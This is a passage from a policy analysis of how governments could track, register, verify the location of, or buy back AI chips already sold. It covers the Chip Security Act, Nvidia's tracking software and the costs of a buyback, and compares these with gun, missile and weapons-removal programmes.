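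Alexander concedes that Plan A would take the US chip industry from about average regulation to being one of the country's most heavily regulated industries. It would also ban the training of new open-weight models after 2030, and might tax consumer hardware if production grew too much. But he notes that the US government already imposed similar requirements, including customer checks and security standards, when it opened the way for some chip sales to China in January 2026, and few people called those rules a threat to freedom.

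The comparison with medicines works well for new chips and for the companies that own most of the old ones. One of Plan A's later measures would let either the United States or China halt the chips in a data center at any time. The comparison works less well there, because no foreign government can shut down an American pharmacy.

The comparison is weakest for small clusters that people already own. Drug regulators follow pills from the factory to the patient, but they do not try to find every pill sold before the rules began. Searching for clusters of 16 to 100 H100e would involve informants, sting operations and inspections of laboratories, offices and perhaps homes. This is closer to enforcing cocaine laws, which Alexander himself cites as a ban that led to police raids and street searches.

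Governments could make the search less intrusive by raising the minimum cluster size they look for. In the concentrated case, a minimum of 100 H100e would spare them the search for 15,000 small clusters but leave about 550,000 H100e uncontrolled. A minimum of 1,000 H100e would leave about 1.9 million uncontrolled. A government concerned mainly about secret training might accept that, but one concerned about misuse of published models would find it harder.

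## Laws and technical trials: registers and location checks for chips already sold

Even without a treaty, export law and tracking software can help governments find chips already sold. But most of these measures apply only when someone sells or ships a chip, so they miss chips that stay where they are. The exceptions are rules on how owners use their chips and orders to report which chips they hold.

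### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act is a US bill that would have the Commerce Department check whether exported AI chips have ended up in countries barred from having them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025).

Congress had not passed the bill by December 4, but it was close. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill, along with two other chip bills. The last senator whose approval they needed agreed on December 3. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than 50 years.

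The final text was still unpublished. In June, Representative Bill Huizenga had offered a full version as an amendment to the House's defense bill (Huizenga, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). Within a year of enactment, Commerce would require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism could be a software check of the chip's location, a periodic audit of the building that houses it, or a periodic statement from a trusted company that it can account for all its chips. Commerce would choose among these and could set different requirements for different regions and companies.

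This requirement would not apply to a chip that never changes hands. A German data center that bought A100s in 2021 and kept them would not need a mechanism. If it sold them to another German company, the requirement would probably apply, because a change of user within a country generally counts as a transfer. The rule would therefore cover old chips gradually, as honest owners resold them.

Other powers in the amendment apply to older exports. Commerce could verify the owner and location of any covered chip that "has been exported," with no cutoff date. It could also keep a record of where covered chips are and who uses them, and require designers, sellers and distributors to supply the information. But the duty to supply information applies to chips "being exported," so a distributor might argue that it doesn't have to provide records of old sales.

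The amendment would exempt chips in the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power. It would also exempt chips not designed or marketed for data centers, such as gaming cards. It would not direct Commerce to require kill switches, limits on where a chip can run, or location checks that need physical changes to hardware. Commerce could waive requirements under certain conditions, including when they would unduly burden American competitiveness.

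The bill has become weaker over time. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, points out in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the original bill gave Commerce 180 days, not a year, to require mechanisms. In the March 2026 text that Rehman quotes, Commerce's rule had to make companies report chips whose location they could not confirm. By June, in Huizenga's version, the rule only "may include" such a duty. Rehman also objects to making the record of chips optional, because it could help verify a later treaty.

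The extra time would let the stock of older chips grow. If the world total keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, manufacturers will add more than 60 million H100e in the year after September 2026. Chips that companies export before the rule takes effect will need a mechanism only if someone later moves them.

### Conditions on exports and on remote use

BIS set conditions when it began to consider H200-class exports to China in January 2026. An independent US laboratory must test the chips before export. For each chip model, a seller may send China at most half as much computing power as it sells to customers in the United States. The buyer must screen its own customers and have procedures to prevent unauthorized remote use.

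These conditions do not apply to the roughly 1.5 million H20s that Chinese companies had already bought legally, or to their older A800s and H800s. They may not cover many new chips either, since Faisal reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s.

A rule issued in November 2026 applies to chips already installed, because it regulates who uses them. Until then, Chinese companies could generally rent American chips in third countries without a US license. As Faisal explains in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (2026), an overseas data center now needs a license to supply companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million points of total processing performance, equivalent to about 760 H100s. Data centers already above the limit have until February 17, 2027, to comply.

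This rule could affect more computing power than smugglers have brought into China. ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies used about a million H100e abroad at the end of 2025, and the biggest known sites are far above the limit. US officials can ask data center operators about most of these chips instead of searching for them. But if the limit applies to each site separately, a Chinese company could keep running models by spreading the work over many small sites.

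The rule also requires licenses to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. This license requirement covers only new deliveries.

### Duties to report a data center

The United States briefly planned broader reporting. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI told the Commerce Department to require anyone who possessed a computing cluster with a theoretical capacity above 10²⁰ operations per second to report its location and total computing power. That threshold equals the combined 8-bit speed of about 50,000 H100s. The requirement covered existing clusters as well as new ones. BIS never finalized a rule for regular reports, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

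The European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive sets a much lower threshold, requiring operators to report each year on data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, enough to power at most about 700 H100s. The requirement applies to old buildings too, but sites used only for defense are exempt. The reports cover matters such as energy and water use, not the number or type of chips. A regulator looking for chips could use them to decide which sites to ask about, but would have to collect the chip data itself.

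Chinese authorities presumably collect some figures too, since an official speech gave a national total for AI computing power at the end of 2025. Foreign governments have no right to see the records behind that total.

### What a chip register would record

A register would need to list each chip separately, because a company that reported only a total could sell some chips and show inspectors others in their place. Each entry would need the chip's serial number, model, owner and building, and the date someone last confirmed them. The owner would report these details, which would be checked against the seller's records.

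Chips are easiest to lose track of when they are resold. Regulators could require both the seller and the buyer to report each transfer, and hold the last registered owner responsible for the chip until the buyer confirms the transfer. An owner who scrapped a chip would have to prove it, for example with a certificate from an approved recycler. Otherwise, an owner could secretly sell a chip and claim it had broken.

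For chips already sold, a government would have to build the register backward. Nvidia could list the serial numbers it shipped to each server maker. The server makers could match those numbers to the machines they built and the companies that bought them, and distributors could add the next buyer. Warranty claims and support requests could show where some chips went later. Current owners would then declare what they hold, and officials would compare the two lists:

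M = D − R − X

D is the number of chips delivered, R the number owners have registered, X the number with proof of destruction, and M the number missing.

The dispute over whether 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips are missing shows why serial numbers matter. The argument is about totals, and a register would make it possible to check whether the company could produce each particular chip. If investigators had the serial numbers of the Blackwell chips found in Shanghai, they could also use a register to find out who last held those chips lawfully.

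Ordinary breakdowns would make it harder to tell which missing chips had been smuggled. Of the 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips that Nvidia had shipped outside China by October 2025, about 20,000 would fail each year at the Delta supercomputer's failure rate, and almost 800,000 at the Llama 3 rate. The higher figure exceeds Epoch AI's median estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China in two years. Unless a register tracked scrapped chips carefully, smuggled chips could go unnoticed among the failed ones.

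Nvidia now collects some of the information a register would need, though for its own purposes. According to reporting by The Information, relayed by Faisal, Nvidia requires neoclouds (companies that buy AI chips mainly to rent them out) to list their customers and how much capacity each one needs before it allocates any chips. Nvidia therefore learns who will use new chips, but not where a neocloud's older chips have gone.

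### How a signal's delay limits a chip's distance

A register depends on people to report honestly. A location check by signal delay depends on the fact that no signal travels faster than light, and it works in four steps:

1. A trusted computer, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it, and returns the result.
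3. The server checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip answered.
4. The server measures how long the reply took.

Nobody can prepare the answer in advance because the number is random. If the round trip takes t seconds and the signal travels at speed v, the chip can be no farther away than

d = v × t ÷ 2.

Signals in optical fiber travel about 200,000 kilometers per second, so each millisecond of round-trip delay allows at most 100 kilometers of distance. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,000 kilometers and cannot be in mainland China. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, would need at least 26 milliseconds.

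An owner can delay a chip's reply to make the chip look farther away but cannot make the reply arrive sooner, so a fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is close to the server. A slow reply may mean only that the network was busy.

The method is accurate to about 20 miles under the best conditions, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but perhaps not Hong Kong from neighboring Shenzhen. The check also cannot show who is using a chip, so it would not detect a Chinese company renting chips in Johor.

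Delay checks also require the chip to be switched on and connected. Avellar (2026) notes in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that the checks give little information about chips during shipping or in a warehouse. The H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong could not respond to a landmark server until someone installed them.

A determined state might still cheat by extracting a chip's secret key, copying it to an ordinary computer near the landmark server, and moving the chip to another country. Voltgrid News reports a warning that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be in a permitted place. But they would need a valid key for every chip they wanted to hide, which should make large-scale cheating more expensive.

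Delay checks would expose dummy servers like those alleged in the Supermicro case, because a server without the original chips could not produce those chips' signatures.

### Nvidia's tracking software

In 2025, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring tool that customers install to see where their chips are and whether they are working properly. It estimates location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

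On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the tool. The company says the tool already monitors more than 100,000 data center chips. That is at most about 1.5% of the Hopper and Blackwell chips it had shipped outside China a year earlier. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia did not say when the requirement would begin, which chip models it would cover or what would happen to a company that refused.

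The main technical problem is supporting older chips. The tool relies on attestation, in which the chip signs a statement about itself. Nvidia says attestation works only on Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin, according to the same report. Without attestation, a server can still send its location, but the owner could more easily falsify it.

The restriction may reflect what Nvidia supports more than what the hardware can do. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a page that campaigns for the bill, cites prototypes of software location checks on H100s. In 2025, Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist who had designed chips, told Reuters that much of the necessary technology was already built into Nvidia's chips. Independent experts it interviewed agreed. A software update could therefore probably add a location check to many H100s, though there is less public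 evidence for the A100.

### Which owners would install an update

Nvidia has influence over its customers because they still want to buy its chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud companies in the region must join the monitoring program to become official Nvidia partners. An executive at International Computer Concepts, an American server company with customers in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if this helped its customers get approval for chips. Because new chips are scarce, such companies might agree to enroll their old ones too.

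A smuggler cannot order from Nvidia openly and has nothing to gain from enrolling. An owner can leave the tool uninstalled, keep the old firmware or disconnect the chips from the internet. Refusing updates has drawbacks, but many owners of banned chips already accept those drawbacks.

The table shows how this affects the main groups of old chips abroad. The second column assumes that China has not joined an agreement.

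| Group | Can US officials or Nvidia put pressure on the owner? | Chips that Nvidia's attestation supports |
|---|---|---|
| Neoclouds outside China | Yes, through future sales | Blackwell and newer |
| Nvidia chips that Chinese companies bought lawfully by the end of 2025 | Very little | None, because they are all older models |
| Smuggled Nvidia chips in China | Almost none | Roughly 30% |
| Huawei and other Chinese chips | None | None |

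The 30% figure follows from Epoch AI's assumption that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells. These are faster than the other smuggled chips, so they make up about half of the smuggled computing power. Many of them could in principle respond to a location check, but their owners would have no reason to allow it.

The lawful and smuggled chips in China make up about 2 million of the 2.57 million H100e estimated to be outside a US-led regime at the end of 2025. No software update from Nvidia would bring many of them under control. An update would affect the floor mostly by bringing in chips from the remaining fifth and by stopping more chips from leaving the countries where owners cooperate.

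Enrolling chips already sold could still help indirectly. If most lawful owners took part, investigators could concentrate on the chips that did not respond, starting with their last known buyers. Owners of chips in American data centers would also have to enroll them or give officials the serial numbers, because otherwise the list of chips that did not respond would include most of the world's stock.

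### The dispute over backdoors

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Foster said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this," though they put nothing in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). By the end of November, Nvidia was preparing to require a form of tracking itself, which makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, at least for new chips.

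The objection about trust is stronger. Nvidia has campaigned under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A backdoor is a hidden way for an outsider to access or control a device. Customers abroad might turn to other suppliers if they thought the US government could access their data centers. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that Nvidia therefore treats backdoors and tracking as the same problem, even though a delay check requires neither a backdoor nor a kill switch.

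The CAIS Action Fund replies that the bill rules out such features. But the concern had some basis, because Foster's own plans for legislation, as he first described them in 2025, included stopping unlicensed chips from starting up, according to Reuters. An owner who installs a harmless location check may reasonably wonder what a later update will do.

The Chinese government has raised the same concern. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Whether or not Beijing believed the denial, the episode gave Chinese companies a reason to distrust American updates for chips they already owned.

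Publishing the software may help a little. Martin reports that Fleet Intelligence is open source, so customers can examine the monitoring program. They cannot examine Nvidia's closed firmware, or the circuits that hold the secret keys, in the same way. If China joined an agreement, it would probably want its own experts to inspect any update and its own landmark servers to measure the delays. Huawei would have to develop a similar check for its Ascend chips, and American officials would have the same doubts about it.

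### How long stronger measures would take

Avellar considers inspections, video checks and delay checks feasible within about a year. Measures that resist tampering would take longer. Under Huizenga's amendment, Commerce would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them. They might therefore not become mandatory until late 2030, and the requirement would then apply only when a company exported or transferred a chip.

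At the Llama 3 failure rate, about 64% of today's chips would still work after four years. The stronger rule would still not cover those that had stayed with the same owner.

A firmware update can make an old chip use a secret key it already has, but it cannot add a well-protected place to store one. Inspectors could instead install equipment in the data center, such as cameras, seals on server racks and devices that monitor network traffic. They could do this for chips of any age from any manufacturer, including Huawei, but only if the owner let them into the building.

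### Who would carry out the checks

BIS would have to follow up when a chip failed to respond to a location check, and it has little spare capacity. Avellar describes its budget as relatively small and its technology as outdated. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the agency in fiscal year 2027, which Avellar thinks would not be enough. The request covers the whole agency, including its licensing work, so only part of it would pay for investigators.

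The agency could not rely on visits alone because there are too many possible sites. In the concentrated case from the treaty search earlier, about 1,100 clusters worldwide had more than 1,000 H100e at the end of 2025. A well-funded inspectorate could visit most of those outside China each year. About 19,500 more clusters had between 16 and 1,000 H100e, and no agency of BIS's size could regularly inspect even the foreign ones.

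Avellar therefore suggests using cheap automatic checks first. If a chip's reply looked wrong, an auditor could ask for a live video tour and choose which racks to see. If doubts remained, inspectors would visit. Video is cheaper than travel, but an owner could stage the tour or use AI to generate the images. Independent auditors could do much of the work, although the accreditation system they would need does not exist yet.

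Rehman points out that the Chip Security Act would allow "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be unannounced. An owner who knew the date could borrow chips for the day or hide undeclared ones.

Informants could help BIS choose where to look. In May 2026, the Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward people who provide credible information about export violations (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). A technician who knows about a hidden cluster can report it however old the chips are, even if the owner won't cooperate and the chips don't support location checks. The reward would need to be large enough to justify the risk, especially for someone living in China.

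## Historical programmes: buying back and removing goods already in circulation

A government that cannot find a chip can offer to buy it from whoever holds it. Governments have tried this with guns and missiles, and have negotiated the removal of nuclear material and chemical weapons. These programmes show how much such offers can recover and which holders refuse them.

### Compensation in the MIRI draft

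Scher and colleagues suggest several offers that governments could make to chip owners. A government could buy chips outright and move them to a monitored data center. It could instead subsidize electricity for owners who keep their chips but house them in monitored buildings. It could also buy broken chips at a lower price and certify their destruction, so that nobody repairs them and uses them elsewhere.

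The draft rates these offers as very useful to a country's own authorities for clusters of 16 to 100 H100e, which satellites and electricity data miss. It rates them as less useful at 1,000 H100e and lists no use for them with larger clusters. Scher and colleagues think compensation could play a large part in gathering chips within a country. But they give no prices, budget or rules on who could sell, and nobody else seems to have worked out a chip buyback in detail.

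### Recovered goods are easier to count than missing ones

In April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Australia's governments then banned self-loading rifles, self-loading shotguns and pump-action shotguns, and paid owners to surrender them. The scheme collected about 640,000 guns in a year, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *The Gun Buy-Back Scheme* (1997). Owners received about A$304 million in compensation, and administration and publicity cost another A$61 million.

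New Zealand banned most semi-automatic guns after attacks on two Christchurch mosques killed 51 people in March 2019. By February 2020, owners had handed in 61,332 guns or had gunsmiths modify them to comply, according to the Office of the Auditor-General's *Implementing the firearms buy-back and amnesty scheme* (2020). The police expected to pay about NZ$120 million in compensation. They expected administration to cost up to NZ$35 million, nearly twice their first estimate.

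Both governments knew how many guns they had collected, but not how many remained. Australian officials had guessed there were about 1.5 million banned guns. Reuter and Mouzos (*Australia*, 2003) report estimates that the scheme recovered between 40% and 80% of them, which would put the original number between 800,000 and 1.6 million.

| Goods | Estimated stock | Recovered or modified | Possible remainder |
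|---|---|---|---|
| Newly banned guns in Australia | 800,000–1.6 million | 640,000 | 160,000–960,000 |
| Newly banned guns in New Zealand | 55,000–240,000 | 61,332 | 0–180,000 |
| New Zealand's military-style semi-automatics | 13,175–15,037 | 10,009, plus 4,211 still being processed | About 800 |

The last row is much more precise because New Zealand's police already had records of military-style guns. For most other guns, they knew who had a licence but not which guns each person owned. They estimated the number of banned rifles by assuming that 5% to 20% of the country's 760,000 rifles fell under the ban. Owners could also turn some legal guns into banned ones by adding a part, so the line between legal and banned guns was unclear. A treaty on chips would have a similar problem with gaming cards, which owners can combine into a cluster.

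Records also helped in Australia, where the state of Victoria had a register of about 220,000 newly banned guns. Owners surrendered about 210,000 guns, but a fifth of those had never been registered. The recovery rate for registered guns was therefore about 76%, or about 70% by Reuter and Mouzos's own figure. Comparing only the two totals would have put it at 95%.

A government buying back smuggled chips would have only poor records of how many there are. Epoch AI estimates the stock in China at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents, so buying 250,000 would leave between 40,000 and 1.35 million.

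### The missing Stingers

The United States had even worse records when it tried to buy back its remaining Stinger missiles from Afghanistan after the Soviet withdrawal in 1989. Stingers are anti-aircraft missiles that one person can fire from the shoulder. The United States had supplied them in the 1980s to Afghan fighters opposing the Soviet army.

Estimates of how many it had supplied vary widely. *Air Defense* (2001), on the military commentary site StrategyPage, gives about 1,000, of which some 500 were left in 1989. A defense writer interviewed by RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, discussed a figure of 2,000 and thought some had never left Pakistan, through which the missiles passed. Rare Historical Photos, a popular history website, describes a $55 million program to buy about 300 missiles and says about 600 were unaccounted for by 1996. *26 stingers retrieved 200 still missing*, in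 the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, reports that more than 200 were still missing after September 2001.

None of these figures comes from an official account of the program. Together they suggest that the buyback left hundreds of missiles outside American control, but they do not give a reliable recovery rate.

The US military also lost track of Stingers it had sold openly to allied governments, according to *Nonproliferation* (2004), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditing agency. The Defense Department was supposed to inspect every exported Stinger each year, but no office kept a complete record of how many the department had sold or to whom. In one country, inspectors found about 30% more missiles than the responsible US office had on file. In another, officials counted the containers without opening them.

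### Who sells first

Owners who have little use for their goods are the most willing to sell them. Reuter and Mouzos call the Australian scheme a massive buyback of "low-risk guns." In Victoria, nearly half of the surrendered guns were low-powered rimfire rifles, almost all the rest were shotguns, and only about one in a thousand was an automatic weapon. Criminals had seldom used the newly banned types before 1996, although gunmen had used them in the best-known mass killings.

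Australia had no mass shootings in the five years after the buyback, but Reuter and Mouzos caution that such shootings are too rare for this to show much. They found that the buyback had at most a modest effect on other killings.

Voluntary gun buybacks in American cities have had a similar problem. A study cited by Reuter and Mouzos found that people turned in few of the pistols young offenders preferred and many guns in unusual or obsolete calibers. The typical payment of about $50 gave criminals little reason to turn in a useful weapon.

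Raising the price is an expensive way to reach the remaining holders. Suppose, for example, that a country has 100 uncontrolled chips. Dealers have 60 and would accept $15,000 for each. Cloud companies have 30 and want $30,000 each. A secret project has 10 and would not sell for less than $500,000 each.

| Price offered for each chip | Chips recovered | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 60 | $900,000 |
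| $30,000 | 90 | $2.7 million |
| $500,000 | 100 | $50 million |

If the government cannot tell the sellers apart, it must pay everyone the higher price. The 30 chips from cloud companies therefore add $1.8 million to the bill, or $60,000 each. The project's 10 chips, which are the most dangerous, add more than $47 million. The first offer would recover 60% of the computing power but none of the secret project's chips.

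Buying the less dangerous chips would still have some value, because nobody could sell them to the secret project later. It would also reduce the number of unexplained chips that investigators have to trace.

### How buybacks can create more supply

A buyback can also encourage people to acquire the goods it is meant to remove. Reuter and Mouzos compare it to a price support program. Buying a gun is less risky when the buyer knows the government may later pay a guaranteed minimum for it. Thieves can sell guns quickly and safely, and owners can sell an old gun and use the money to buy a better one.

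Replacement would be a serious problem for a chip buyback, because Nvidia's GB300 offers 2.3 times as much rated speed per dollar as the H100. If smugglers could supply both at similar markups, an owner who sold 100 H100s at their full price could replace them with GB300s totalling 230 H100e. A buyback that begins before governments stop the smuggling could therefore increase the uncontrolled stock.

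A cutoff date would reduce this risk. Chips have serial numbers, so a government could pay only for those the manufacturer shipped before the program was announced. It could also check each number against a chip register and refuse stolen chips.

The CIA's Stinger buyback may have pushed up prices. StrategyPage writes that it only made the missiles more expensive on the black market. Dawn reports that the price was $65,000 in the early 1990s, including the middleman's commission, and that after September 2001 the owner alone received $120,000. Holders who waited a decade got almost twice as much. American urgency after the September 11 attacks probably explains part of the rise, so these prices do not show how much the original buyback contributed.

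Chips lose value with age, so their owners would usually lose by waiting to sell. A government could exploit this by announcing a buyback price that falls every month, which would encourage owners who want to sell to do so early. This would work less well during a shortage, when rents for old chips can rise.

### Parts and broken goods

Australia also received goods it had not planned to buy. Owners handed in machine guns, grenade launchers and other weapons that were already illegal before 1996, and officials told the states to pay for them. The Northern Territory paid A$460,000 for 22 aircraft cannon. One dealer in Tasmania claimed about A$2 million for five tonnes of machine gun parts. Payments for weapons and parts that the law did not cover came to at least A$7.5 million. Parliament had to pass a second law so that the federal government could reimburse the states.

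The auditors blamed poor planning, though some of these purchases removed weapons more dangerous than those the scheme was meant to collect. A chip buyback would need prices for circuit boards, memory and incomplete servers before it opened, because Chinese repair companies can use these parts to keep other chips running.

Queensland's first version of the new law let owners remove "inoperable" guns from the register. Two dealers sold a substantial number of these guns, and people in other states reassembled them without any registration record. Queensland then changed the law. A chip register would avoid this loophole if it required proof of destruction before removing a chip.

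Broken chips may also cost more to buy back than Scher and colleagues imply with the phrase "reduced cost". Chinese companies charge up to $2,800 to repair a banned chip. If a working H100 sells for $25,000 and a repairer expects to fix half of the dead ones, each dead chip is worth roughly $10,000 to the repairer, and the government would have to offer at least that much.

New Zealand's police had a good method for keeping surrendered guns out of circulation. At collection events, a machine press crushed each gun in three places, and staff tracked it until it was destroyed. They then compared their computer records with the storage crates and checked the shredded metal for recognizable pieces. Auditors found no evidence that any gun had gone missing in police custody.

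### Amnesty and registration

People who hold goods illegally seldom hand them in if they expect to be prosecuted, so American gun buybacks usually let people stay anonymous. Police may test a gun to see whether it was used in a crime, but they do not use the test to pursue the person who brought it in.

An amnesty can also persuade owners to declare goods that they refuse to give up. In 2001, New South Wales ran a four-month gun amnesty without compensation. Owners surrendered 5,772 guns and registered 72,000. A government that mainly needs to know where chips are might get more from a registration amnesty than from an offer to buy them.

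Amnesties have been less successful with criminals. Australia's 2017 national amnesty brought in 57,000 guns, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2018). That equals about a fifth of the more than 260,000 guns then thought to be in the illicit market. The Australian Border Force's *National Firearms Amnesty 2017 report* says the organizers mainly sought unregistered "grey market" guns and expected few from the black market.

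Some of those guns had probably been missing since the original buyback. At a Senate hearing in 2012, a senator cited a media release saying that guns never registered or surrendered after 1996 made up much of the illegal market. An official of the Australian Crime Commission, asked how many had been eligible for surrender in 1996, said the figure "might be a little elusive."

In a chip buyback, letting sellers stay anonymous would conflict with the search for smugglers, because investigators would want to trace the serial numbers. The government could promise not to prosecute sellers while still pursuing their suppliers, but dealers might not cooperate if they expected to lose those suppliers or face revenge from them. American officials would have to make the promise too, because many owners in China have more to fear from US sanctions than from Chinese law.

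Registration takes time even when most owners are law-abiding. New Zealand opened a gun register in June 2023 and gave owners five years to join. After three years, 63% of license holders had joined and registered 683,435 guns between them, according to New Zealand Police's *NZ gaining a complete picture of all lawfully-held firearms* (2026). The Firearms Safety Authority's *Licensing and Registry Snapshot* (2026) puts the total at 703,894 by the end of July 2026. The police expect about 1.1 million by the 2028 deadline.

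Guns last much longer than five years, but at the failure rate in Meta's Llama 3 training run, 43% of today's chips would have failed before such a register was complete. The register also lists only lawful guns. New Zealand's police seized 57 prohibited guns in 2024 and 120 in 2025, according to the country's public broadcaster, RNZ (2026). These seizures show that banned guns are still in circulation, but not reliably how many.

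Owners also need to trust the people who run the register. During New Zealand's buyback, an outside company changed the computer system without police approval, and a gun dealer gained access to the records of 436 people. Thieves could use a similar leak from a chip register to find small offices that contain hardware worth millions of dollars.

### Uranium and chemical weapons

Programmes to remove highly enriched uranium from research reactors and former Soviet states began with better records. The uranium was reactor fuel, but a state or terrorist group could also use it in a bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union had supplied most of the reactors that used it, and their shipping records, along with international inspectors' accounts, showed where much of it was.

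Most of these transfers depended on willing governments, which could withdraw their consent before the material left. Kazakhstan told the United States about a poorly protected Soviet stock of highly enriched uranium, and in 1994 American aircraft removed about 600 kilograms in exchange for money and aid. Belarus agreed in 2010 to give up its highly enriched uranium, but suspended the arrangement in 2011 after new American sanctions.

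When the main record of a stockpile is the holder's own declaration, removing everything declared does not show that nothing is left. Syria, for example, joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under the threat of American air strikes and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International teams had removed or destroyed the declared stock by the middle of 2014. Inspectors then found repeated gaps in the declaration, and an international investigation concluded that the Syrian government had used the nerve agent sarin again in 2017.

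The convention lets any member request a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member state, and Scher and colleagues copy this right in their draft. They also cite Iraq, where the United Nations set up a commission to oversee the destruction of banned weapons after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq's failure to comply led to an American and British bombing campaign in 1998.

### How chips differ from guns and missiles

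A gun can work for many decades, so buying one back can prevent decades of use. Stingers age faster: StrategyPage thought the missing missiles' batteries were dead by 2001, and the writer interviewed by RFE/RL doubted that the missiles still worked. Chips also wear out within years, although 70% to 90% probably survive the first three. Buying back a chip therefore prevents only the few years of use it had left.

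Chips in use also need electricity and cooling, unlike hidden guns. Large holders who reject a buyback offer must keep paying for both and risk detection. But these pressures give a government little leverage over someone with 16 chips or anyone who keeps chips in storage.

The biggest difference between chips and guns is that chips earn their owners money. Most people who surrendered a gun lost no income, but an H100 rented out 70% of the time earns about $12,000 a year after running costs. An owner will expect the purchase price to cover several years of that income.

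Offering lawful owners free hosting in a monitored building could be a cheaper alternative. At the same rate of use, an A100 costs about $2,450 a year to run and earns its owner $3,800 to $7,200 after those costs. If the government paid the running costs, the owner's income would rise by a third to two-thirds. New Zealand gave gun owners comparable choices. They could have a police-approved gunsmith modify some guns at public expense, or apply to keep a banned gun for a specific legal purpose, as 1,750 did.

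### What the smuggled chips would cost

Too few resale prices for AI chips are public to give a reliable market price for the 660,000 smuggled H100e in Epoch AI's median estimate. The table instead uses server prices alleged in the Supermicro case, the Financial Times's report of chip sales in China in 2025, and two years of rental income from an H100.

| Basis for the price | Price per H100e | Cost of 660,000 H100e |
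|---|---|---|
| Supermicro servers | $17,700 | $11.7 billion |
| Sales in China | $22,700 | $15.0 billion |
| Two years of H100 rental income | $24,000 | $15.8 billion |

The rental figure is probably too high for the whole stock, because Blackwell chips supply about half of the smuggled computing power and rent for only about half as much per H100e as H100s do. Adjusting for this lowers the total to about $12 billion.

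A reasonable central estimate is therefore $12 billion to $15 billion, if every owner sold at the market price. Uncertainty about the number of chips affects the total more than the choice of price does. At $22,700 per H100e, the total would range from $6.6 billion to $36 billion across Epoch AI's interval.

Even the central estimate of the purchase cost is at least 26 times the $450 million that the Trump administration requested for BIS for fiscal year 2027. Running the buyback would add relatively little to this, because Epoch AI's median estimate is 466,000 chips, fewer than the number of guns Australia collected in a year, and each chip is worth far more than a gun.

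Buying the small clusters for which Scher and colleagues recommend compensation would cost about as much. In the concentrated case from the treaty search, about 15,000 clusters of 16 to 100 H100e held a total of 550,000 H100e at the end of 2025. At $22,700 per H100e, buying them would cost about $12.5 billion, or more than $800,000 per cluster on average. Many owners could accept free hosting instead, so the total could be much lower.

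### Why a hostile state would not sell

These prices apply to owners who care mainly about money. A hostile government will compare the offer with what the chips could do for its security. If it cannot buy replacements, even a very high price may be too low. It could also forbid private companies on its territory from selling their chips abroad.

A foreign buyback might even help such a government. China could sell old A100s and keep its newest chips. At $22,700 per H100e, the A100s that Chinese companies bought before the 2022 controls would bring in about $1.4 billion, which China could spend on Huawei's newer chips.

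States have given up weapons they no longer needed. By 2004 the US State Department had worked with foreign governments to destroy more than 8,155 shoulder-fired missiles, which GAO describes as "excess." Few governments are likely to see advanced AI chips as excess while the chips are scarce and profitable.

If China joined an agreement, its government could run the buyback itself, pay in yuan and penalize owners who refused to sell or declare their chips. Dealers and small companies would then have good reason to cooperate. But the Chinese government would end up with the chips, so other members would need to watch them being destroyed or delivered to monitored data centers.
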